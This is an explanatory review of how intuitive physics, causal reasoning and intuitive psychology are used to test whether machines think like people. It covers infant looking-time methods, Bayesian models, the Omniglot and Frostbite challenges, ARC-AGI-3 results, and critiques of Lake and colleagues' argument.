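# Intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology as tests of whether machines think like people

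## Background: how the understanding of infants and machines is tested

Intuitive physics is the everyday, untaught understanding of how objects persist, move, support one another and collide. Causal reasoning is working out what caused an outcome, and what would happen, or would have happened, if one thing were different. Intuitive psychology is the everyday understanding of others as agents with goals, costs, preferences and beliefs. Psychologists have long studied these abilities in infants and adults, and over the past decade AI researchers have used their methods to test machines. Much of that work goes back to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which argued for giving machines these abilities.

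### A leaning tower of blocks

Anyone who looks at a tower of wooden blocks that leans a little can say whether it will probably fall, which way it would go, and roughly how far the blocks would scatter. They can also say what would happen if someone bumped the table, and whether it would help to glue the top two blocks together or swap the bottom one for a block of lead. They can answer the glue question without practicing it first.

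*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) reports an experiment in which 13 people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. Each person saw 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 66% of their answers matched the outcome of an exact physics simulation. The researchers proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. On this account, a person builds a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, runs it forward several times with slightly different guesses about where the blocks sit and what small forces might disturb them, and reports how much of the tower tends to fall. A computer version of this noisy simulation followed people's average ratings closely (a correlation of 0.92), while the exact simulation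 did much worse (0.64). People rated one delicately balanced tower among the most unstable in the set, though it stays up. The noisy simulation makes the same error because almost every slightly different version of that tower falls.

A computer can also predict, without simulating anything, whether a tower of blocks will fall. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) took neural networks already trained to classify photographs and retrained them on images of simulated towers, two to four blocks high, labelled by whether each tower fell. These networks take the pixels of an image as input and output the probability that the tower will fall. The researchers generated 180,000 towers and held back about 12,000 for testing. PhysNet, the network that did best on simulated towers, was correct for 89% of the new simulated towers and 67% of the photographs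 of real ones. Ten human volunteers did worse on the simulated towers and about as well on the real ones.

Pattern recognition means learning which features go with which answers, without representing how the data came about. Model building means constructing an internal description of the scene and how it works, which can then be used to answer any number of questions. A score on "will it fall?" can't distinguish the two, and PhysNet scored at least as well as people on that question. Lake and colleagues pointed out that a pattern recogniser may need new features or training for each change to the problem, such as glue, lead or a jostled table, whereas a simulator needs only a changed input.

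This contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Lerer and colleagues also trained PhysNet to predict where the blocks would land, and networks that had never seen towers of a certain height still did about as well on them as people. When the researchers greyed out patches of an image, the output changed mainly when the patch covered an unstable joint between blocks, which is where a person would also look. The people had also spent years handling objects before the test. The range of questions a single system can handle is therefore a better basis for comparison than the number of training examples.

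### Generative models and Bayes' rule

The standard mathematical form of the model-building approach is a generative model, which specifies how likely each possible state of the world is before anything is observed, and how likely each observation is in each state. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities to calculate how likely each state is, given what someone observed.

Suppose that in a certain playroom 10 towers in every 100 have glue between the blocks. A glued tower survives a bump 90% of the time and an unglued one 20% of the time. You bump a tower and it stays up. How likely is it that someone glued it? Of the 10 glued towers, 9 survive. Of the 90 unglued ones, 18 survive. So 27 towers are still standing, and 9 of them have glue: one in three. In symbols,

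P(glued | stands) = P(stands | glued) × P(glued) / P(stands) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33.

The initial 10% is called the prior, and the revised 33% the posterior. The same numbers can be used to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen tower survives a bump (27%). If the children start gluing more towers, so that half now have glue, the posterior rises to 45 in 55, or 82%, without any new observations of bumped towers. Lake and colleagues contrast this approach with a discriminative model, which goes straight from observation to label. A discriminative model trained in the original playroom could learn that a surviving tower has a one-in-three chance of being glued, but it would have no basis for calculating the overall chance of survival or the new posterior when glue becomes more common.

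Battaglia's noisy simulation is also a generative model, but it is far too big to write out as a table of probabilities, so the computer samples from it by running it. It is a causal model as well, meaning an internal description of how events are produced, which can be used to predict, explain and imagine changes. Not every generative model is causal. You can use a table of barometer readings and storms to infer either one from the other, but you can't learn from it that pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather.

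### Core knowledge

Core knowledge is the theory that infants have a few early systems of knowledge, each for one kind of thing. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argued that studies of infants, animals and adults in different cultures point to four such systems, and possibly a fifth. They argued that this evidence fits neither the older view that the mind is a single all-purpose learning device nor the view that it is a large collection of special-purpose devices, each shaped by evolution for one job.

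| System | What it represents | A characteristic limit or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that hold together, move along connected paths and affect one another only by contact | Infants can represent only about three at a time |
| Agents | Beings that pursue goals by efficient means, respond to one another and look at what concerns them | Infants do not treat the motions of inanimate objects as aimed at goals |
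| Number | Approximate quantities of things seen or heard, which infants can compare, add and subtract | Six-month-olds need a ratio of about 2 to 1 to tell two sets apart; adults need 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Space | The distances, angles and directions of surrounding surfaces | The system ignores the colour and smell of those surfaces |
| Social partners (candidate) | Who belongs to one's own group | Six-month-olds look longer at a woman who has spoken to them in their native language |

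Researchers can use limits like those in the right-hand column to recognise the same system in different creatures. Monkeys, for instance, lose track of objects beyond about four, and human adults can follow only three or four separately moving things at once.

The list has since grown to six systems in *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024): places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Spelke places them between perception and belief. They work automatically and without awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can directly see, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind an action.

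Intuitive physics corresponds to the object system, and intuitive psychology to the systems for agents and social beings. Causal reasoning has no system of its own, but *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the American defence research agency DARPA, treats the object system as the foundation for understanding causality. Gunning also notes that developmental psychologists disagree about whether the systems are separate or interact from the beginning of life, though they agree that the abilities appear early.

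### The violation-of-expectation method

Infants cannot report what they know, and young ones can barely reach for things. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies under eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that for them the toy had ceased to exist. But the babies may only have lacked the motor skill to search. Spelke (1994) offered a strict criterion, under which a creature knows something about its surroundings only if it systematically uses that knowledge to infer what it cannot perceive. Hiding an object is an obvious way to test this, provided the test does not require reaching.

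Researchers use the violation-of-expectation method to infer what infants expect from their surprise at an impossible event. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment with babies aged five and a half months. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they grew bored and their looking dropped to a set level. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path and showed two test events. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box were no longer there. The babies looked longer at the impossible event.

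The babies had already grown bored of watching the screen turn through the full half circle, so a simple preference for new sights should have drawn them to the possible event. In a control condition, the box was placed out of the screen's way, and the difference in looking disappeared. In a later experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in it but did not appear in the window. Babies looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. Babies who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, looked equally at both events, presumably because they now had an explanation.

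Researchers measure looking time in a fairly standard way. An observer watches the infant and ends the trial once the infant has looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, or when a maximum time has passed. Some laboratories repeat the opening event until the infant's interest has fallen far enough (habituation), and others show it a fixed number of times (familiarisation). The effect is the looking time for the unexpected event minus that for the expected one.

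Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of how long infants look at expected and unexpected events, covering 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. Some studies tested physics, for example by showing a ball that rolls off a platform and hovers. Others tested psychology. In these, infants watch an agent leap over a barrier, the barrier changes, and the agent either takes a new, efficient path or repeats the leap, which is now inefficient. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event, or 0.29 of a standard deviation. Because this effect is small, the experiments support conclusions about groups of infants but seldom about one baby. Infants also looked about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were visually new but otherwise ordinary. Habituation influenced this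 response to visual novelty, while age influenced the response to unexpected events, so Kunin's team concluded that surprise at unexpected events is not just interest in new sights. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret particular infant findings.

### Four kinds of machine, and a substitute for looking time

What researchers can measure in a machine depends on its output, because they cannot time its gaze as they can an infant's. Four kinds of system appear repeatedly in this field.

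Image classifiers take a picture and return a label, so they can only be tested on whether the label is right. Lerer's networks began as image classifiers.

Game-playing networks take in the screen and return a move. The best known in 2016, the deep Q-network, learned to estimate the long-run score each available move would bring, without building a model of the game. According to Lake and colleagues, it reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games after about 924 hours of play on each, compared with about two hours of practice per game for the professional player it was measured against.

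Video predictors come closest to the situation of an infant watching a stage. These networks learn from unlabelled video by filling in missing parts or predicting what comes next, and the rest of the video supplies the correct answers. Some predict pixels. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA, predict a compressed internal description of the coming frames, which can leave out unpredictable detail. Researchers measure the difference between the prediction and what then appears, called the prediction error, and treat it as the model's "surprise". *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers show the model two videos that are alike except that one contains an impossible event, record the error at each moment, and compare the results. The model passes the pair if its error is larger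 for the impossible video, so guessing would pass half of the pairs.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, had adapted the infant method to AI with a measure closer to Bayes' rule. They calculated how far each new frame moved the model from its prior to its posterior. In the playroom example, seeing the bumped tower stand raises the probability of glue from 10% to 33%, a shift of 0.29 bits, while seeing it fall lowers the probability to about 1%, a shift of 0.09 bits, so standing is the more surprising result. They also adopted the kind of careful controls psychologists use. In one pair, a plank falls on a block and ends up flat on the floor, as if the block had vanished. In a mirror-image pair, the plank falls on bare floor and ends up propped on a block that was never there. A model that showed more surprise at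 any flat plank would gain nothing across the two pairs. The training videos also included planks lying flat for ordinary reasons, so the final image was not new to the model.

Researchers still use prediction error in this way. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the model's error was consistently higher when an object was teleported to a random place than when the scene was unaltered. However, prediction error is an imperfect substitute because it can also rise when a video contains more movement, whether or not anything impossible happens. Averaging over a whole clip mixes the error from an impossible event with the error from everything else. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) presents frame-by-frame error curves that are nearly the same for the possible and the impossible video, so a little noise can determine which average is higher.

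Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked where the error arose. They tested a V-JEPA model partway through its training on video from cameras worn by young children. They marked the place and time of each violation, then scored the model once on the whole scene and once on the marked region. Of 150 pairs, the model passed 47 on both scores, failed 60 on both, passed 24 only on the marked region and passed 19 only on the whole scene. Those 19 would count as successes in an ordinary test, even though the model's error in the marked region was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, so the problem varies with the model. Still, a pass rate based on whole-video averages needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as evidence that the model understands objects.

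Vision-language models, which include commercial chatbots that accept pictures, take images or video together with text and answer in text. Because they output only text, Garrido and colleagues could not apply the surprise measure to them and instead showed them both videos and asked which one was impossible. The models are therefore tested more like Battaglia's adult volunteers than like infants. They have to understand the question and put an answer into words, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at either step or from a poor grasp of the scene.

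## What Lake and colleagues proposed

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* appeared as a preprint in April 2016, and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017 with commentaries from other researchers and a reply. Neural networks had recently caught up with people at labelling photographs and at many video games, and press reports often credited this to their brain-like design. Lake and colleagues admired the results but doubted that a machine that scored as well as a person must have learned the way a person does. They described the abilities they thought were missing and two problems on which researchers could measure progress. Other researchers later built a test with separate parts for physics, causes and minds, which Lake and colleagues had not proposed.

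### The ingredients

Lake and colleagues sorted the missing abilities, which they called ingredients, into three groups. The first is "start-up software", meaning abilities present early in development. They listed number, space, physics and psychology as early domains and concentrated on the last two. Both would help someone learning an unfamiliar video game. Intuitive physics lets the player see lasting objects that move and collide, so when a later level adds a new creature, the player only has to learn about that creature. Intuitive psychology lets the player learn by watching others. Someone who sees an expert steer around every bird can conclude, without dying in the game, that birds are dangerous.

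The second group concerns learning, which Lake and colleagues saw as building models quickly. Its three parts are compositionality, learning-to-learn and causality. Compositionality means making new ideas out of familiar parts. A person who sees an odd two-wheeled vehicle for the first time notices wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars, and can recognise another one or sketch a new design. Learning-to-learn means that experience with earlier tasks makes later ones quicker to learn. Someone who has played other video games expects that touching a fish or a bird in a new game will do something, good or bad, and avoids a polar bear that follows them.

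Lake and colleagues called a generative model causal if its steps resemble, at some abstract level, the way the world produces the data. Some neural networks of the time generated convincing handwritten digits, but by steps that had little in common with moving a pen. A program that draws one stroke after another is more causal in this sense. Lake and colleagues regarded infants' understanding of objects and agents as causal models too, and thought that much later learning consists of extending these models and building similar ones for other subjects. Causality is therefore part of their whole proposal rather than a third early domain beside physics and psychology, although later tests of machines include it as one.

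The third group is about speed. Working backwards from a picture to its causes can mean searching through an enormous number of possible explanations, yet people grasp a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggested that pattern recognition explains this speed, which gives neural networks an important role in their proposal. A network could learn from many past searches to go straight to a likely explanation. Similarly, a player might at first plan each move using a model of the game and, after practice, make the routine moves out of habit.

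Lake and colleagues claimed that people have these abilities by the time they learn a new letter or a new game, that people use them in that learning, and that the machines of 2016 mostly lacked them. This doesn't require the abilities to be innate. Lake and colleagues described their discussion as "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients", and they allowed that some ingredients may come from experience. They also called the list incomplete. It leaves out language because they expected language to build on the other ingredients.

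### The Characters Challenge

The first challenge is to learn a new handwritten character as a person does. The standard benchmark of the time, MNIST, had 6,000 training examples of each digit, and the best networks misread only 0.2% of new images. A person can learn to recognize an unfamiliar letter from one example, and can also write it, break it into strokes, and invent other letters that would suit the same alphabet.

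To study this, Lake and two co-workers had compiled Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. It comes with five tasks: recognise a new character from one example, work out its strokes, write new examples of it, invent characters for a given alphabet, and invent characters freely. In the recognition task, the program receives one image and must find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet.

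Their own system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a small program for moving a pen. The program picks short movements from a library, joins them into strokes, and specifies how the strokes connect. Running it again produces a slightly different drawing of the same character. Given one image, BPL uses Bayes' rule to search for pen programs that could plausibly have produced it. BPL can then use a single program to write more examples of the character, identify its strokes, or calculate how probable a second image would be if that program had produced it.

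Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report in *The Omniglot challenge* that people made errors on at most 4.5% of recognition trials, BPL on 3.3%, and the best neural network of 2015 on 8.0%. On the drawing tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's work from people's, and guessing would have made them right 50% of the time. They were right 52% of the time about new examples, 49% about new characters for a given alphabet, and 59% about the breakdown of characters into strokes.

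Lake and colleagues reviewed three years of other researchers' attempts at their five tasks. Many researchers had made the recognition task easier by choosing the 20 characters from different alphabets and adding rotated copies of the training characters. One popular type of network had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions, 13.7% on the original task, and about 30% when trained on only five alphabets. BPL's error rate stayed near 4% with five alphabets. Another network reached 1.5% on characters from a single alphabet, but it had also trained on rotated and distorted images. No new system had attempted all five tasks.

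Later researchers mostly worked on one task at a time. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work on recognition still used the mixed alphabets. For drawing, *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that judges' guesses don't measure variety, so a program that reproduced its one example with a slight wobble might fool them. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) again compares drawings by people and machines, but its models trained on all of Omniglot except three characters per alphabet. They saw over 1,400 characters, including many from the alphabets in the test, whereas BPL could manage with about 150 from other alphabets. Machines have matched people at recognising new characters when given extra training material. Lake and colleagues had asked for one system that does all five tasks after seeing a few alphabets, and none of these later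 projects attempted this.

### The Frostbite Challenge

In Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, so it can't add another. When the igloo is complete, the player must reach it before time runs out. Birds, bears and the water are deadly. Doing well requires planning several steps ahead, and the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many other Atari games at a human level, played Frostbite poorly.

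| Player | Playing time | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | About 2 hours | 100% |
| Random play | None | About 1.5% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| DQN with better use of stored experience | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | Full training | 83% |
| DQN with a further change to the network | Full training | 96% |

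Machines had almost matched the professional's score by the time Lake and colleagues wrote, and the gap they cared about was in playing time. Two of them, Ullman and Tenenbaum, each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then practised the game for 15 to 20 minutes. Ullman scored 7,810 and Tenenbaum 6,710, against the professional's average of 4,335. These are single games by two of the authors, so they are only an illustration, but 20 minutes is far less than the machine's 924 hours.

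The other half of the challenge is a list of eleven altered goals. A person who knows Frostbite could try to get the lowest possible score, come as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or beat a friend "but just barely". They could also try to die as quickly as they can, finish each level at the last possible moment, touch every floe exactly once, or teach someone else to play. A player with a model of the game can use the same model to plan for a new goal. The DQN has only its estimates of the long-run score, which would lead it to the wrong moves if the goal became a low score. Lake and colleagues expected that changing the colours of the objects would ruin its play too. They made a similar point about Go, where a skilled human can adapt to a board with holes in it without relearning the game.

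### Whether the comparison is fair

A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and the DQN are not really doing the same task. People come to Frostbite after years of handling objects, watching other people and, often, playing other games, while the DQN starts with no experience. On this view, the 924 hours are little evidence of how well either learns, because people did most of their learning before they played Frostbite.

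Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that a machine meant to learn like a person should not have to either. For them, the useful question was what the prior knowledge consists of and how a learner applies it. They also doubted that practice on many similar tasks would be enough. One system of the time, Actor-Mimic, first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play on each. On a new game, it could then reach scores in one or two million frames that would otherwise have taken four or five million. That is still five to nine hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found that people could reach those scores in minutes.

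The reply is fair, but it limits what the learning curves can show. If the person's advantage is prior knowledge, the curves show that the DQN lacks some of it, but not which part. The missing part could be an infant's grasp of objects and agents, or the habit, picked up from other games, of collecting things and avoiding monsters. Lake and colleagues were themselves only speculating when they attributed the person's speed to intuitive theories and model building. The altered goals are better evidence because they test what a player can do with knowledge of the game, however long it took to acquire.

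### Two hours of play, and easier games

Researchers have addressed playing time with a test called Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), and BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), both reached human level on this test, as measured by an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. *Bigger, Better, Faster* reports that no agent had yet matched people on all 26 games without far more play.

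Frostbite remained one of the hard games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists the scores, after two hours of play, of eight agents that learn a model of each game. BBF and EfficientZero are not among them. The best agent scored 1,476 and the newest scored 221. Random play earns 65 and the human player 4,335, so the best agent closed about a third of the gap between them. All eight agents learn a model, as Lake and colleagues recommended, but they have to learn it from pixels, without the knowledge of objects that a human player already has.

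Machines given unlimited practice had already surpassed people at Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) credit *Agent57* (2020) and related work with superhuman scores on every one. They then tested what networks trained this way could do by altering games in ways that should make them easier. In Frostbite, they lined up the ice floes and stopped them moving. A DQN that scored 5,431 on the normal game fell to 198, and a newer version, i-DQN, fell from 6,198 to 0. The researchers also recruited more than 100 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing it and then an altered version. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games, including Frostbite.

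In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a network can do well by watching the paddle. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after hitting the ball, the DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. Another network, IMPALA, still averaged above human level across the altered games, though it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 that people also played. These results support what Lake and colleagues expected of networks trained on a single game. They do not cover the altered goals, because each game's aim stayed the same.

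### Unfamiliar games in 2026

Large language models, which have already trained on vast amounts of text, code and often images, can now learn new games quickly. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that write out their reasoning before they act. The games were new ones that 32 people had learned while in a brain scanner. The models had no training on these games, but they received some general hints about games of this kind and a text version of each screen that gave the colour and position of every object. Most needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time, whereas two networks trained on the games from scratch needed orders of magnitude more.

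The models were less reliable than people, however. They solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people and 28% for a relative of the DQN. They also gained less from having won a level. When they won it again, they took a median of between 45 and 88 moves, compared with 32 for people. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route move for move, even after describing a shorter one in their written reasoning. Botos and colleagues also tested an agent much closer to the 2016 proposal. It works out the rules of a game by approximate Bayesian inference and plans by simulating them. It solved 64% of the levels, but its designers had given it the kinds of rules that such games can contain.

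ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of the same ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a coloured grid that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. The games assume only core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects and space. *Schema* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of moves an agent needs with the number a person needs when first playing the game. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so an agent can't do well by trying everything. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the person on a level earns only a quarter of the credit for it.

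People could solve all of these games, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *Results* for November lists scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Smaller models score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October. Scores also depend heavily on memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests.

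*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises the concern that the models may have already seen the 25 public games, which were online before some of the models came out. This is a good reason to distrust near-perfect scores on those games. It is a weaker objection to the results for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested on games it does not release to the public.

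Some of the agents literally build models. The system described in *Schema*, for example, writes a program that simulates the game it is playing. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared similar agents with 64 people who thought aloud as they played. Both groups drew analogies with familiar games and tested hypotheses. But half of the successful human attempts included a rough description of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, compared with 14% of the successful AI attempts. The AI records also contained exact descriptions, some as precise as a movement of six pixels. Part of this difference may come from how the attempts were recorded, since people talking during a game are bound to be vaguer than a program keeping notes.

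The best models of 2026 have therefore met one part of the Frostbite Challenge, at least in turn-based games: they can learn an unfamiliar game with as little play as a person. Lake and colleagues also asked for systems that need as little training data as people do. If the training on text counts, these models use far more, and the reviewer's objection now applies in reverse, because the machine starts with more experience than any human player. ARC-AGI-3 rewards only finishing each level in few moves, so a perfect score doesn't show whether a model could pursue the altered goals, such as losing the same game on purpose or beating a friend by a single point.

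## Why these three domains: the argument and its premises

Lake and colleagues wanted to help engineers build better machines, and a list of promising ingredients was enough for that. Researchers who test machines on the same abilities also need a reason to think that success or failure in these domains reveals how a machine works. Most of the reasoning below is in the 2016 article, though not as a list.

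1. Abilities that appear early in life are available when a person later learns something new, and that learning probably builds on them.
2. People understand each domain through a causal model, which lets them answer open-ended questions about it.
3. The domains are easy for people and were hard for the neural networks of 2016.
4. So a machine's performance in these domains shows whether it builds models or only recognises patterns.

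Lake and colleagues argued for the first three steps. The fourth step goes from advice about building machines to a case for testing them, and their own remarks only partly support it. Some of the best criticism comes from the 27 short commentaries published with the article.

### Are the abilities early, and does later learning build on them?

Abilities that appear early are almost certainly still available later. A six-year-old who picks up a video game, for example, has known for years that objects don't vanish. It is less certain that later learning builds on these abilities. Lake and colleagues say that the earlier an ability appears, the more likely it is to be foundational, so the argument can be no stronger than the evidence about when each ability appears.

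According to their summary of the infant research, two-month-old babies already expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through one another. From about three months, babies also begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones. The line of research behind this last claim has since been questioned.

In 2007 the psychologist J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. Another character helped the climber and a third hindered it, and the infants preferred the helper. Hamlin's laboratory later repeated the result, as did at least one independent laboratory, but three other teams could not. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes a much larger attempt, for which the researchers registered their plans in advance. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. The results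 include 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than previously estimated, appears later, or does not exist.

The replication has its own limits. The researchers left out almost half of the infants they tested. They also used video instead of the original study's live puppet show, though ManyBabies, the network of laboratories behind the project, notes that Hamlin reported a replication with video in 2015. Even so, the replication provides far more evidence than infant researchers usually have. The 76 looking-time studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled averaged 25 infants each.

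The result is about what infants prefer, not what they understand. A baby might see that one character is blocking another and still not care which of them to reach for. The separate evidence that infants expect agents to take efficient paths to their goals comes from looking times and is unaffected. But the replication removes one reason to think that babies in their first year judge helpers and hinderers. Researchers who give help-or-hinder scenes to AI models should therefore compare the models' answers with those of adults or older children.

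It is also uncertain when other parts of intuitive psychology develop, though the case for an early ability is stronger for goals than for beliefs. Lake and colleagues wrote in their overview that infants understand other people's goals and beliefs, but later acknowledged that psychologists disagree about whether infants' expectations involve mental states at all. They also mentioned that the way children handle false beliefs, such as someone's belief that a toy is still where it used to be, changes between the ages of three and four. In *Children begin with the same start-up software, but their software updates are cultural*, Clegg and Corriveau point out that children in the United States, China and Iran all get better at understanding false beliefs, but at quite different ages. They add that few researchers have studied how these early abilities develop outside Western, industrialised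 and wealthy societies.

Early appearance alone is also weak evidence that an ability is foundational, since infants do some things early that later learning may not need. Spelke and Blass offer better evidence in *Intelligent machines and human minds*, arguing that the ways infants and inexperienced animals understand space, objects and goal-directed action remain central to adults' intuitive thinking and to the brain systems that support it. In *Understand the cogs to understand cognition*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording call the choice of abilities "in some ways arbitrary or idiosyncratic". They suggest that intuitive physics and intuitive psychology might both grow out of a more basic ability to predict what one will sense after acting. If so, that ability would be the foundation, and separate tests of physics and psychology would be measuring two of its products. They admit that nobody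 yet knows which account is right.

### Do people use causal models or cues?

The second step is the most disputed. The main alternative is that people rely on cues, simple signs that usually go with the right answer. Eyes are a cue that something is an agent, and so is starting to move without a push. Some psychologists have proposed that intuitive psychology consists entirely of cues.

Lake and colleagues replied with an example in which one character heads for a box and a second steps into its path. People usually see the second character as hindering the first, and a simple rule that anyone who blocks another's path is bad would give the same answer. But if the first character is a known villain, blocking it might be good. If the box contains something harmful and the first character doesn't know it, the second is protecting the first. If the first character knows about the harm and wants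 the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. Each variation requires another exception to the rule, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

On the model-based account, a person assumes that each character has goals and beliefs and chooses a reasonably efficient way to get what it wants. The person can then work backwards from the movements to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. If the first character turns out not to know what is in the box, the person revises only the beliefs they attribute to it, and the same reasoning gives a new answer without an added rule.

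This is a good argument against a short list of cues, but a weaker one against a very long list, because a large neural network can store many exceptions. Lake and colleagues accepted that, with enough examples, deep learning might approximate infants' reasoning without learning anything general about goals, but they thought it unlikely that people learn this way. Their case therefore depends on people handling new exceptions correctly the first time they meet them. The box example makes this plausible, but it is a thought experiment and provides no data on how people answer.

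Several commentators accepted that people have more than cues but doubted that their knowledge is as orderly as a theory. In *Theories or fragments?*, Chater and Oaksford noted that most people believe they understand how a fridge stays cold until someone asks them to explain it. They compared human knowledge to case law, in which judges decide each new case by linking it to earlier ones and nobody makes the whole body of decisions consistent. Lake and colleagues answered that a judge chooses precedents by the nature of the offence, not the plaintiff's surname. They argued that even someone who reasons from remembered cases must store them in a form that records what caused what.

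Davis and Marcus, in *Causal generative models are just a start*, objected to the idea that people simulate physical events. If you carry small creatures in a closed steel box, you can predict that they will stay inside even if you don't know what they are, how they move or where you will take the box. A physics engine, however, needs a precise description of the scene before it can start. They also argued that simulation can be more accurate than people are. The engine Battaglia's team used for block towers could easily handle a balance beam or a gyroscope, but people often misjudge balance beams, and most find gyroscopes mystifying.

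Lake and colleagues replied that game engines are themselves rough, with simplified shapes and coarse time steps, and that researchers would need experiments to find out how rough the mental version is. This answers the complaint about unnecessary detail, but it does less to explain the balance beam, since even a rough simulator should correctly predict how such a simple device behaves.

Other proposals lie between cues and simulation. In *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, Forbus and Gentner argue that most everyday physical knowledge is qualitative, as in "the higher the heat, the quicker the water will boil". People can draw conclusions from such relationships with very little information and carry them over to new situations by analogy. Forbus and Gentner cite a program that learned intuitive ideas about force from a series of sketches and moved from simple to complex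 ideas in the same order as children.

In *Human-like machines: Transparency and comprehensibility*, Patrzyk, Link and Marewski recommend making judgements about people with heuristics, short sequences of if-then rules that specify what information to look for, when to stop looking and how to decide. They also show that goals alone are sometimes not enough for such judgements. A sheriff carrying out an execution and a hired killer both want someone dead, and an observer needs to know about roles and obligations to tell the two situations apart.

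None of these critics thinks that people merely match pictures to labels. They dispute how complete and detailed the underlying knowledge is, and whether people use it by simulating. The second step holds if "causal model" covers rough, partial and qualitative knowledge of how things happen. It is much less secure if the term means that people run a simulation whenever they answer a question about objects or agents. A correct answer to a question like the one about the steel box is therefore no evidence that a person or a machine is simulating.

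### Easy for people, hard for machines

People find intuitive physics easy only within limits, since they make mistakes about block towers, balance beams and gyroscopes. Lake and colleagues excluded school physics from their claim, noting that people find gravity, atoms and electrons hard to learn about. People easily understand everyday physics, such as that a cup will stay on a table.

The evidence that the domains were hard for machines was also weaker than the argument makes it seem. In physics, PhysNet could already predict whether a tower would fall about as well as people could, so the remaining gap was in the range of questions it could answer. In psychology there was hardly any evidence. Lake and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet applied deep networks to scenes that require inferring what agents want, so their claim about that domain was a forecast.

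They also showed the captions that a neural network had written for three news photographs. One caption described people fleeing a disaster as "a group of people standing on top of a beach". The network had identified the people and the beach but missed the forces at work, the people's state of mind and the reason they were there. The example involves all three abilities, but the evidence is a few striking errors from a single program, with no count of how often the program was right.

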